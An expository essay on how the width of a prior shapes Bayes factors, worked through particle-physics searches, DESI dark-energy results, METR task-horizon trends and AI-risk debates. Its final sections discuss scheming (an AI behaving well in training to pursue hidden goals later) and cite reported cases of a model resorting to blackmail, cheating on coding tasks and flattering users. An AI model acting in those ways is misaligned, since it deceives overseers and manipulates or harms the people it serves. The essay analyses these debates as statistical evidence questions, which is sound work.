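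Sprenger offers a different remedy from Spanos. His score measures distance from the null as a loss of predictive accuracy, which gives discrepancies a common unit. Spanos instead leaves the researcher to judge each discrepancy by subject knowledge. According to Robert, Sprenger also values the score because researchers can use it without committing to the null being true or even likely. Sprenger and Robert agree that the purpose of a test is to guide action, while Spanos rejects that framework. As with severity, users of Sprenger's score still have to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

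Severity also favors sharp hypotheses, but in a different way from the Bayes factor. In the cells example, any true cell outside 41 to 45 would have refuted A, so A passes a severe test if the result is cell 43. Hypothesis B allows every cell in a row of 100, so it could not have failed. Extending B to 1,000 cells would not make the test of A any more severe. But severity doesn't give odds between the two hypotheses, so a person who has to bet on one still needs a probability for cell 43 under B.

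## Physics cases in which the width decides

A Bayes factor for a point null is worth calculating only if someone takes the exact value seriously, and the size of the factor depends on how wide a range of values the alternative allows. Many statisticians doubt that anyone believes an exact null. Cousins, a particle physicist, quotes Vardeman's claim that competent scientists treat their own theories as "convenient fictions". He also quotes Kadane, who spent 15 years looking for a null he could seriously believe and found only one, in a test of an astrologer.

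Cousins replies that physicists hold such beliefs all the time. Their null is usually the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. They expect a larger theory to absorb it but still reduce to it as a limiting case, as relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds. A physicist can therefore believe that the photon's mass is zero, or at least far closer to zero than any instrument could detect. Hundreds of searches for effects beyond the Standard Model have failed to reject it, which supports this attitude.

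Some null hypotheses in physics, however, are artificial. When researchers at Fermilab looked for top quarks produced singly, their null was that this never happens, although the Standard Model predicted that it does and few doubted it. The researchers mainly wanted to measure the rate. Almost nobody would have put a lump of prior probability on a rate of zero, so the natural result to report was an estimate with an interval.

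### Three scales

Cousins traces the paradox to three widths on the parameter's scale. The first, ε₀, is how far the quantity could lie from the null value if the null is true. The second is the standard error s, and the third is the alternative's prior width τ. The paradox can arise whenever

$$\varepsilon_0\ll s\ll\tau$$

A null hypothesis much narrower than the standard error behaves like a point null. When ε₀ is that small, replacing a point null with an interval of width ε₀, as Lovric would, changes almost nothing.

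In the textbook case, the noise in a single measurement and the sample size determine s, and default rules base τ on the same noise. In particle physics, the three widths often come from separate sources. ε₀ comes from established theory, s from the beam and detector, and τ from speculation about undiscovered forces.

Cousins accepts that a team may design an experiment with a particular prior width τ in mind, but he finds the connection between τ and the standard error tenuous when an existing general-purpose detector is used for a new measurement. This weakens the case for letting the prior narrow along with the standard error. The mixture of a sharp lump and a diffuse spread, which Leamer called peculiar, is common in particle physics.

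### A forbidden decay

In the 1980s, physicists searched for a decay of the long-lived neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. Earlier experiments had ruled out a branching fraction (the probability that a kaon decays this way) of 10⁻⁸ or more, and the new search aimed for a sensitivity of 10⁻¹². The Standard Model forbids the decay at that level, though an extended version might allow it at 10⁻¹⁷ or below. Seeing it would have meant a new force. Cousins therefore puts ε₀ at 10⁻¹⁷, s at 10⁻¹² and τ at about 10⁻⁸.

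The Occam factor, s/τ, is then 10⁻⁴. Most fields would consider a result at z = 4 overwhelming. The best-fitting rate then has about 3,000 times the null's likelihood, but multiplying by 10⁻⁴ leaves the null favoured by 3.4 to 1. At z = 5 the best-fitting rate has about 270,000 times the null's likelihood, so the new force is favoured by 27 to 1 after the penalty.

These figures leave out the effect of the prior's shape. Cousins says that many experimenters think in orders of magnitude, although he is not sure this means their belief is spread evenly over the logarithm. The table compares an even spread over the fraction with an even spread over its logarithm, assuming normally distributed errors. The last column represents the first version of the experiment, which reached an error of about 10⁻¹¹ and found no sign of the decay. The estimate in that column is taken to be exactly zero.

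| Prior on the branching fraction | z = 4 | z = 5 | Estimate of zero, error 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 to 1 for the null | 67 to 1 for a new force | 800 to 1 for the null |
| Uniform in the logarithm, 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 98 to 1 for a new force | 6,800 to 1 for a new force | 1.5 to 1 for the null |

Both priors have the same upper limit, which came from earlier experiments and is undisputed. The Bayes factors they give still differ by a factor of about 130 at z = 4 and more than 500 when the search finds nothing. Cousins gave a new force a prior probability of about 1%. After a result at z = 4, his probability would be below 1% with the first prior and about 50% with the second.

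The uniform prior is hard to reconcile with the decision to build the experiment. If the decay exists, this prior gives a 90% probability to fractions above 10⁻⁹, so a tenfold improvement on earlier searches would probably have been enough to detect it. The most expensive part of the improvement would let the experiment reach fractions from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, a range with a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 under the uniform prior and 1 in 9 under the logarithmic prior. The logarithmic prior's lower limit is debatable but matters little, since raising it from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹² only increases the 98 to about 220.

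More data would settle the disagreement over the prior's shape. If the true fraction were 4 × 10⁻¹², halving the error would typically raise z from 4 to 8, and the data would then favour a new force by about ten billion to one even under the uniform prior.

Searches for proton decay have a similar hierarchy. By watching nearly 10³⁴ protons for several years, physicists can detect rates as low as about one decay per proton in 10³² years. Cousins puts s at about 10⁻³² per year and τ, when the searches began, at perhaps 10⁻²⁸ per year, which again gives an Occam factor of 10⁻⁴. The null is extremely sharp, because the rate of the only known Standard Model mechanism contains a factor of about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. Here some of the alternative's range came from certain unified theories that predicted rates the experiments could detect, so a search that finds nothing counts against those predictions.

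### Evolving dark energy

Cosmologists use the name dark energy for whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Its behaviour depends on w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, dark energy is the energy of empty space and w is exactly −1 at all times. The usual alternative lets w change as the universe grows:

$$w=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today. ΛCDM is the point null w₀ = −1, wₐ = 0, and it has a physical interpretation that many cosmologists accept. The alternative has no comparable theory behind it. Patel, Chakraborty and Amendola (2024), in *The prior dependence of the DESI results*, point out that cosmologists introduced w₀ and wₐ purely to describe data, so physics gives little guidance on their ranges.

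The dispute began with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and uses a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe to measure cosmic distances. Its first results, in 2024, favoured evolving dark energy when combined with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest observable light, and supernova catalogues. The second release, in 2025, raised the significance to as much as 4.2σ.

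Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, calculated Bayes factors for the second release using DESI's uniform priors, from −3 to 1 for w₀ and from −3 to 2 for wₐ. The table shows their log Bayes factors converted to odds, alongside DESI's significances. Pantheon+, Union3 and DES-SN5YR are supernova catalogues, and DES-Dovekie is a recalibration of DES-SN5YR.

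| Data combined with DESI | DESI's significance | Best fit's lead over ΛCDM | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7σ | 10 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| CMB | 3.1σ | 520 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| CMB, Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 210 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| CMB, Union3 | 3.8σ | 6,000 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 for evolving |
| CMB, DES-SN5YR | 4.2σ | 36,000 to 1 | 28 to 1 for evolving |
| CMB, DES-Dovekie | not given | not given | 1.3 to 1 for ΛCDM |

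In the second row, the same observations give 3.1σ against ΛCDM and a Bayes factor that slightly favours ΛCDM. Averaging over the two parameters reduces the support for the alternative by a factor of about 900, which cancels its better fit. *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (Ong, Yallup and Handley, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, calls this an instance of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The team also used a million simulated data sets to check the p-value for DESI alone, which fell from 0.093 to 0.066, so a faulty p-value does not explain the conflict.

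Ong and colleagues convert the 28 to 1 into 3.07σ with the same kind of inversion that the papers on exoplanet atmospheres use. The result is a lower bound on the significance, not an upper bound as they call it, so the gap between 3.07σ and DESI's 4.2σ means little.

### How much comes from the width

Patel and colleagues varied the prior ranges of w₀ and wₐ in an analysis of DESI's 2024 release. DESI had reported Bayes factors for evolving dark energy over ΛCDM of about 1.9 with Pantheon+, 11 with Union3 and 16 with DES-SN5YR. The likelihood was negligible near the lower limits of the priors, so extending them only increased the penalty on evolving dark energy. With Pantheon+, lowering the limits from −3 to −4.6 for w₀ and −5 for wₐ was enough to favour ΛCDM. With DES-SN5YR, the limits had to fall to −15.4 for w₀ and −18.5 for wₐ.

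Other teams had already used ranges this wide. Patel and colleagues list the ranges used by the Planck satellite team, which mapped the CMB, and by the Dark Energy Survey (DES), which produced the DES supernova data. The next table shows the 2025 results of Ong and colleagues rescaled to those ranges.

| Ranges used by | w₀ | wₐ | With CMB, DES-SN5YR | With CMB, DES-Dovekie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
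| DESI | −3 to 1 | −3 to 2 | 28 to 1 for evolving | 1.3 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| Planck | −3 to 1 | −5 to 5 | 14 to 1 for evolving | 2.7 to 1 for ΛCDM |
| DES | −10 to 5 | −20 to 10 | 1.2 to 1 for evolving | 30 to 1 for ΛCDM |

The strongest result for evolving dark energy disappears under the DES ranges, but the outer parts of those ranges are hard to justify physically. Lodha, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements*, give the formula for how dark energy's density changes when w is constant. By this formula, when the universe was half its present size, the density was 1/64 of today's if w = −3 and less than a trillionth of today's if w = −15. Patel and colleagues call the larger limits "not unreasonable", but ranges that wide may include universes nobody has proposed.

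### How much comes from the data

With DESI's ranges fixed, replacing DES-SN5YR with Pantheon+ changes the Bayes factor by about 150. Recalibrating the DES supernovae changes it by about 37. Moving from DESI's ranges to the DES ranges changes it by 22.5, and moving to Planck's changes it by 2. The penalty for width explains why a 3.1σ result can come with a neutral Bayes factor. Within the narrower ranges, the choice of supernovae mostly determines whether the Bayes factor favours evolving dark energy.

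Ong and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict between data sets. If ΛCDM is true, DESI and DES-SN5YR disagree by 2.95σ, just above the 2.88σ threshold they use to account for having run 248 tests. Letting w vary reconciles the two data sets, which is why the alternative scores so well. When DES-Dovekie replaces DES-SN5YR, the disagreement falls to 1.96σ and the preference for the alternative disappears. They conclude that the preference came from calibration rather than a physical signal.

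The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half is too strong, because a Bayes factor of 1.3 is too close to even odds to be evidence against evolving dark energy. Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, report that the team behind the recalibration still found odds of 5 to 1 for evolving dark energy. Ong and colleagues attribute the difference to their own broader priors, the other team's additional CMB data, and software settings. Layton and colleagues also mention the newer Unite catalogue, which combines Pantheon+ with the DES supernovae and gives 3.1σ but only weak Bayesian evidence.

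DESI's scientists have a different argument for robustness. Lodha and colleagues described w in many ways, some without a fixed formula, and found the same trend each time. This answers the worry that the two-parameter formula created the effect, but it does not address calibration, and they acknowledge that their analyses assume reliable data. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) also gives w more freedom and reports about 180 to 1 for evolving dark energy with DES-SN5YR but only 4 to 1 with Pantheon+. A more flexible alternative need not score worse if its prior is different, but the result still depends on which catalogue is used.

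### A prior that reverses every positive result

Layton and colleagues changed the prior's shape by using the Jeffreys prior, a general rule that Jeffreys published in 1946. This is different from the Cauchy prior he favoured for testing a mean. It gives more weight to parameter values where a small change would alter the predicted data more, and it yields the same answer however one writes the parameters.

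Their uniform priors ran from −2 to 0 for w₀ and from −2 to 2 for wₐ. With DESI, the CMB and DES-SN5YR, these gave about 38 to 1 for evolving dark energy. The Jeffreys prior, cut off at the same limits, gave about 250 to 1 for ΛCDM. The average improvement in fit was nearly the same under both priors, and the estimates of w₀ and wₐ barely changed. Almost all of the shift toward ΛCDM, a factor of nearly 10,000, came from the penalty.

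This effect is larger than that of any choice of supernovae, but it is weaker evidence about dark energy than its size suggests. The prior's density peaks where w₀ and wₐ are both zero. With those values, dark energy would thin out like ordinary matter, and the universe would lack the accelerating expansion that dark energy was meant to explain. Advocates of evolving dark energy never expected such values. As with the over-wide prior for Mercury's orbit, much of the penalty is for possibilities that earlier observations had excluded.

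Layton and colleagues found that narrowing the limits hardly affected their result. Cutting the allowed area to a quarter changed the logarithm of the alternative's marginal likelihood by 0.1 with the Jeffreys prior and by 1.36 with the uniform prior. But both smaller regions still contained the peak at zero, so this stability doesn't show that the prior is reasonable. Their results fully support their claim, which is only that the Bayesian preference for evolving dark energy depends on the prior. They do not claim that their prior is the right one or that the data exclude evolving dark energy.

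### What better measurements would settle

Suppose later observations halve the errors on w₀ and wₐ while the estimates from DESI and the CMB stay the same. The fit would then favour evolving dark energy far more strongly, while the penalty would grow only fourfold. With DESI's ranges, the Bayes factor would go from 1.8 to 1 for ΛCDM to about 20 million to 1 against it. It would be nearly a million to 1 against ΛCDM with the DES ranges, and about 200 to 1 against with the extra penalty from the Jeffreys prior. If ΛCDM is true, the estimates should instead move towards it, and halving the errors would typically give a Bayes factor of more than 1,000 to 1 in its favour with DESI's ranges.

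Those figures assume that the errors are random. A calibration error affects many supernovae in a catalogue together, so collecting more of them does not average it away. The odds for evolving dark energy from DESI and DES-SN5YR alone rose from 2.3:1 with DESI's first release to 4.8:1 with its second. As DESI's measurements improve, either a real effect or a calibration error could produce that rise. Telling them apart requires independent supernova calibrations and agreement between catalogues.

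## Vague AI risk models and the critic's choice of range

The teams arguing about dark energy published their prior ranges, so anyone could redo the calculation with different ones. People who argue about the risks of advanced AI rarely publish prior ranges. They say that capabilities might jump suddenly, or that AI systems might develop goals of their own, without saying how large a jump or which goals. A critic who wants to score such a claim against data has to choose a range, and the score can depend more on that choice than on the data.

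### An invented jump in capability

The following example is imaginary. Suppose researchers measure AI capability on some scale, forecast the next system from the steady trend, and find that it exceeds the forecast by 2.5 standard errors. A critic compares two hypotheses. One is that there was no sudden jump, so the true excess is zero. The other is that there was a jump of some size between 0 and W, with all sizes equally probable. Measured in standard errors, the Bayes factor for the jump is

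$$\mathrm{BF10}=\frac{\Phi(2.5)-\Phi(2.5-W)}{W\,\varphi(2.5)}$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. When W is above about 5, the numerator is very close to 1 and the Bayes factor is roughly 57/W.

| Largest jump allowed, W | Bayes factor | Probability of a jump, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.6 to 1 for a jump | 93% |
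| 5 | 11 to 1 for a jump | 92% |
| 10 | 5.7 to 1 for a jump | 85% |
| 57 | even | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 against | 36% |
| 1,000 | 18 to 1 against | 5% |

As with normal priors, only one side has a limit: no choice of W gives the jump more than 13.6 to 1.

The shape of the prior matters here too. If the prior is uniform in the logarithm of the jump's size from 0.1 to 1,000, the data favour the jump by about 3 to 1. If it is uniform in the size itself over the same range, as the critic's is, the data count against the jump by 18 to 1.

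### What a critic can fairly charge

The critic's width of 1,000 is fair if the holders of the jump hypothesis would have accepted any outcome equally readily, claiming success as confidently for an excess of 900 standard errors as for one of 3. In that case the 18 to 1 result against them is fair too, because they gave very little probability to a result near 2.5.

People who hold a vague hypothesis can also cheat by narrowing its range after seeing the result. If they claim they always meant a jump of 2 to 3 standard errors, the Bayes factor becomes 22 to 1 in their favour. If their range really went up to 1,000 standard errors, the change makes the Bayes factor nearly 400 times more favourable to them with no new data.

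Holders of a vague hypothesis can also protect themselves from failure by narrowing its range after seeing the result. If the excess had been exactly zero, a stated range of 0 to 10 would have lost by 8 to 1. If they then shrink the range to between 0 and 0.5, they lose by only 1.04 to 1. They can therefore win heavily if there is a large excess and lose almost nothing if there is none.

Yudkowsky argues in his essay on precise and vague theories that probability theory doesn't allow this kind of cheating, as long as people record their predictions in advance. He adds that the number of predictions also matters. If someone had written the exact sequence of twenty coin tosses in a sealed envelope beforehand, he would suspect the coin, but only if that person had sealed one envelope and not a million. Likewise, if a group of writers has published dozens of AI scenarios, one of them may match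 events by luck, so a fair score has to include the ones that failed.

### What the holders can answer

If a critic assigns a vague AI risk model a range that its supporters never asserted, they can say that the critic has refuted somebody else's hypothesis. Yudkowsky's calculations assume that likelihoods are "fixed properties of a hypothesis", so neither supporters nor opponents may change them.

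His experiment with whole numbers from 0 to 99 shows the effect of such a change. A result of 51 favoured the precise theory over the vague one by 10 to 1. He also considers a theory of complete ignorance, which gives every number 1%. A critic who rewrote "in the fifties" as "anywhere from 0 to 99" would turn the vague theory into this one and increase the precise theory's lead to 90 to 1. The change would also remove the vague theory's 9 to 1 advantage over ignorance. If the results are 52, 51 and 58, they favour the vague theory over the precise one by about 800 to 1 and over ignorance by about 730 to 1.

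The holders can also admit that an outcome is possible without thinking it as likely as every other outcome. Suppose they put 90% of their prior evenly on jumps of up to 10 standard errors and spread the other 10% evenly up to 1,000. They would then accept that a jump of 900 standard errors is possible, but the data would still favour their hypothesis by 5.1 to 1. So the critic cannot infer, as is common, that the holders spread their probability evenly over a range because they would not have ruled out any of it. To justify a width of 1,000, the critic has to show that the holders thought enormous jumps about as likely as modest ones.

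Many disputes about AI risk concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI system will hide its aims from its developers. On these questions, a critic can't increase the penalty on a vague model by widening the range of possible outcomes. If the model gives even odds, the Bayes factor against it is at most 2 to 1. A critic who claims a larger factor must show that the model gave the actual answer a probability below one half, which requires evidence of what its holders predicted.

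The critic's own model has a width too, because few people who expect steady progress think the excess over a forecast is exactly zero. If "no sudden jump" allows anything up to one standard error, it predicts the result about 3.5 times as well as an excess of exactly zero does. In this case the added width helps the critic, reducing the lead for a jump with W = 10 from 5.7:1 to 1.6:1.

When two vague models both comfortably cover the data, the choice of ranges largely determines the Bayes factor. Suppose the critic's model leaves the rate of steady progress so open that the excess could be anywhere from 0 to 20 standard errors, and the critic gives the rival a range of W = 1,000 standard errors. Both ranges contain the estimate, so the Bayes factor is close to the ratio of their lengths, 50 to 1 for the critic's model. It would be about the same if the estimate were 5 or 15 standard errors.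 With the original estimate and W = 10, the Bayes factor favours the rival by 2 to 1.

The critic's range should count as the holders' own if they stated it or if their recorded forecasts imply it. Otherwise the critic can still report the flip point, the width at which the data stop favouring the holders' hypothesis, as with a sensitivity curve. In the invented case, the data favour a jump unless its holders spread their expectations evenly over more than 57 standard errors. This is true whatever anybody believes, and from it the holders can see which ranges would put them on either side of the flip point.

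If people who hold a vague AI risk model refuse to state any range, a critic can reasonably say that their claim can't be scored and has gained no support from the data. That is a serious criticism of a forecast, but it doesn't mean that the data favor a rival hypothesis by 18 to 1. To gain support from the next result, they have to state a range before seeing it, as with any elicited prior.

### A change in the growth of AI task lengths

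Some evidence is strong enough that the choice of width hardly matters. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly timed on skilled people, and ran each AI model about eight times on each task. They fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the time people take, and defined the model's time horizon as the time at which the curve passes 50%. They found that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

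METR later enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. In January, METR (2026) announced the change and reported a doubling time of 130.8 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. We can ask whether these figures favour an unchanged doubling time of 207 days or an unspecified different one.

Doubling times are positive and people compare them by ratios, so a logarithmic scale is natural. The interval from 107 to 161 is also almost symmetric on that scale. Its length is ln(161/107), or 0.409, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.104. The two doubling times differ by ln(207/130.8), or 0.459, which gives z = 4.4.

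The alternative needs a prior on the logarithm of the change. With a normal prior centred on no change, typical changes are about a factor of two in either direction if τ = ln 2, and about a factor of ten if τ = ln 10. The first row of the table uses the figures above. The second row also allows for the uncertainty in the 207 days, treating the two errors as independent. The last row uses METR's estimate for models since 2023 on the old tasks, which is 165.3 days with an interval of 129 to 211.

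| Comparison with 207 days | z | Bayes factor, τ = ln 2 | Bayes factor, τ = ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, 207 taken as exact | 4.4 | 2,000 to 1 for a change | 720 to 1 for a change |
| New tasks, 207 uncertain | 3.3 | 34 to 1 for a change | 13 to 1 for a change |
| Old tasks, 207 taken as exact | 1.8 | 1.2 to 1 against | 3.7 to 1 against |

In the first row, a critic cannot plausibly widen the alternative enough to reverse the result. That would take a τ of about 1,700, which means that, under the alternative, the doubling time typically changes by a factor of about 10⁷³⁸. Even in the second row, the typical change would have to be a factor of about 10¹³ before the data favoured an unchanged rate.

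The width of the prior does matter for the old tasks. With a normal prior centred on an unchanged rate, the data favour a change by at most about 1.7 to 1, whatever the width. If the prior's typical changes exceed a factor of about 1.8, the data favour an unchanged rate instead. Two analysts with sensible priors could therefore reach opposite conclusions, though both conclusions would be weak.

Replacing the old tasks with the new ones changes the Bayes factor at τ = ln 2 by a factor of about 2,300, while raising τ from ln 2 to ln 10 changes the first row by a factor of less than 3. This is a strong reason for caution about the 2,000 to 1, because the 207 days came from the old tasks and the 130.8 from the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their distribution of difficulty. On the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its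 estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes steepen the trend even though the models are the same.

The two fits also share data. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, some in revised form, in its new collection of 228. Models released between 2023 and early 2025 contribute to both doubling times. The errors are therefore not independent, although the second row assumes they are, and the published intervals do not show how strongly the errors are correlated. Kwa and colleagues point out that an easy or hard selection of tasks tends to shift every model's horizon in the same direction, which affects the trend less than it affects any single estimate.

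Overlap would matter even more if the alternative came from the earlier paper. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models and suggested that growth might have sped up. If someone had set the alternative at exactly 143 days, the January figure would favour it over 207 days by about 11,000 to 1. But the fit since 2023 includes models from 2024, so part of that support would come from data already used to choose the alternative.

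METR then corrected its horizons in March 2026 by removing a penalty that had made its fitted success curves too shallow. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that other reasonable curves lower them by up to 35%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. There are about 6.5 doublings between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Cutting only the Claude Opus 4.5 figure by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by about 5%. With the same standard error and τ = ln 2, the odds for a change fall from 2,000 to 1 to about 270 to 1. A 35% cut reduces them to about 50 to 1. Either cut changes the Bayes factor more than widening the prior to ln 10 does.

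The correction seems to have had little effect on the trend. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's later figures, which use data to April 2026, as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole period. The later fit also includes newer models, so the comparison does not isolate the correction's effect.

Results from newer systems may not make the estimate much more precise. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One of the method's main authors also warns, in a post on its limitations (METR, 2026), that many people overstate the precision of the horizons.

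It is also unclear what a faster doubling time means. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in horizons.

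By METR's January estimates, nearly half of the doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were below 30 minutes. Some of the faster growth since 2023 could therefore come from doublings being easier in that range. The 2,000 to 1 ratio is good evidence that the difference between doubling times of 130.8 and 207 days is not just chance. It is weaker evidence that AI progress sped up, because the change of tasks and the uneven scale could each explain part of the difference. A wider prior would not correct either problem.

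### A dispute about counting goals

Published arguments about AI risk seldom include anything like METR's standard errors. One of the best-known disputes concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In a report, the researcher Joe Carlsmith considered an argument based on counting the possible schemers. A system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer could do well with almost any long-term goal. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so training seems likely to produce one.

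This argument is about whether a hypothesis deserves higher prior odds because more goals are compatible with it. It does not conflict with the penalty on vagueness, which acts through the marginal likelihood. Allowing more goals lowers the marginal likelihood only when some of them predict the data badly. If a schemer with any goal would behave well in training, every goal predicts good behaviour equally well, and adding goals leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged.

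Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's AI Optimists essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the counting argument by applying its reasoning to a case with a known answer. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers elsewhere, so counting functions suggests that the network should fail on new pairs. In practice, networks learn to add them.

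The essay says the share of those functions that get more than half of the new sums right is too small for standard software to compute. It is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million. Successful learning therefore overwhelmingly favors any hypothesis that gave it even a modest probability over the hypothesis that training picks evenly among the functions.

Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. They object that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gets 50% for any event. Choosing between a prior uniform in a quantity and one uniform in its logarithm poses the same difficulty, but goals don't even have an agreed scale.

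Defenders of the counting argument reply in the comments that they never proposed spreading probability evenly over functions. One says that any sensible prior gives more weight to simple specifications, which makes the success of neural networks unsurprising. The same commenter argues that good performance in training says little about goals, because a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goals were. Another commenter asks what counting adds to the argument once specifications are weighted by simplicity. The reply is that most goals differ from human values under every measure that seems reasonable.

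That reply removes the objection to an even spread, but the critic still has no definite distribution to test, because nobody in the exchange writes down a distribution over goals and calculates the share that would lead to scheming. Belrose and Pope put the final probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", but they do not derive it from prior odds and a Bayes factor. Someone who started at 10% would need a Bayes factor of 111 against scheming to reach 0.1%. Belrose and Pope mainly claim that the arguments for starting higher are unsound, so a reader who rejects the counting argument could still reasonably end up well above 0.1%.

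### A dispute about unfalsifiable theories

The charge of vagueness is more direct in a dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences and that sufficiently powerful systems with such preferences will kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for the AI company Mechanize, reply that this theory "only ever explains data after the fact". They say the result is the same whether Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything.

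In a Bayes factor, a vague claim made in advance has a fixed score, possibly a poor one, but a claim reinterpreted after the result has no valid score because its holders have changed the probabilities. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the claim's original wording with its later wording, and Barnett and colleagues assert the pattern without giving dated pairs of statements.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares are also vague about what a mature AI will prefer but nearly certain that its preferences won't suit humans. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call these preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". A critic who penalised them for spreading their probability over a huge number of possible preferences would be scoring them on a question they declined to answer.

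Yudkowsky and Soares give a definite answer only about future systems, so the dispute is over what their theory implies for present ones. Barnett and colleagues say the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely or never happens. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers trained the systems to show it.

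Suppose, for illustration, that friendly behaviour has a probability of 99% under the rival theory that AI systems are easy to make safe. If its probability under the alien-preferences theory is 10%, friendly behaviour favours the rival by about 10 to 1. If it is 90%, the Bayes factor is only 1.1. The two sides largely agree on what has been observed but disagree about how probable the alien-preferences theory made it. The critics in effect assume something like 10%, and the theory's holders something like 90%. A dated forecast would be better evidence of that probability than either side's present reading of the theory.

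Barnett and colleagues also compare friendly AI with a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. This argument is persuasive about coworkers because they so rarely poison people. It relies on those low prior odds and does not show that the cookies are evidence against a plot, since a poisoner would bring them too. The dispute is about whether alien preferences deserve similarly low prior odds.

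Yudkowsky and Soares do cite observations in their favour, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. They say a theory of alien drives predicts such cases, and they contrast it with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is distinctly human and fits a theory of "human drives" better.

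Both could be right, because they compare the alien-drives theory with different rivals. The same cases could favour it over a theory that AI is easy to make nice, but less than they favour a theory of human drives. If the cases do favour human drives, as Barnett and colleagues say, they are less probable under the alien-drives theory than under the human-drives theory. Evidence could then count against the alien-drives theory, which weakens the charge that it is unfalsifiable.

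A commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objects to their claim that only empirical evidence can support the theory. Theoretical arguments can legitimately change the theory's prior odds, but they cannot give it a Bayes factor from observations unless they also imply how probable those observations were.

Neither side in the counting dispute or this one calculates a Bayes factor or states a parameter prior from which a reader could calculate one. Yudkowsky calculates likelihood ratios in his essay, but for invented experiments, such as one whose possible results are the whole numbers from 0 to 99. Anyone who claims that the penalty on vagueness has refuted one of these AI risk models therefore has to use numbers that neither side supplied.

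The two sides could avoid most of the argument over ranges by giving probabilities for yes-or-no questions before the answers are known. Suppose one side gives a particular failure in next year's AI systems a probability of 70% and the other gives it 20%. If the failure occurs, the result favors the first side by 3.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favors the second by about 2.7 to 1. Four independent questions with these same probabilities, all turning out the same way, would favor the first side by about 150 to 1 or the second by about 51 to 1.
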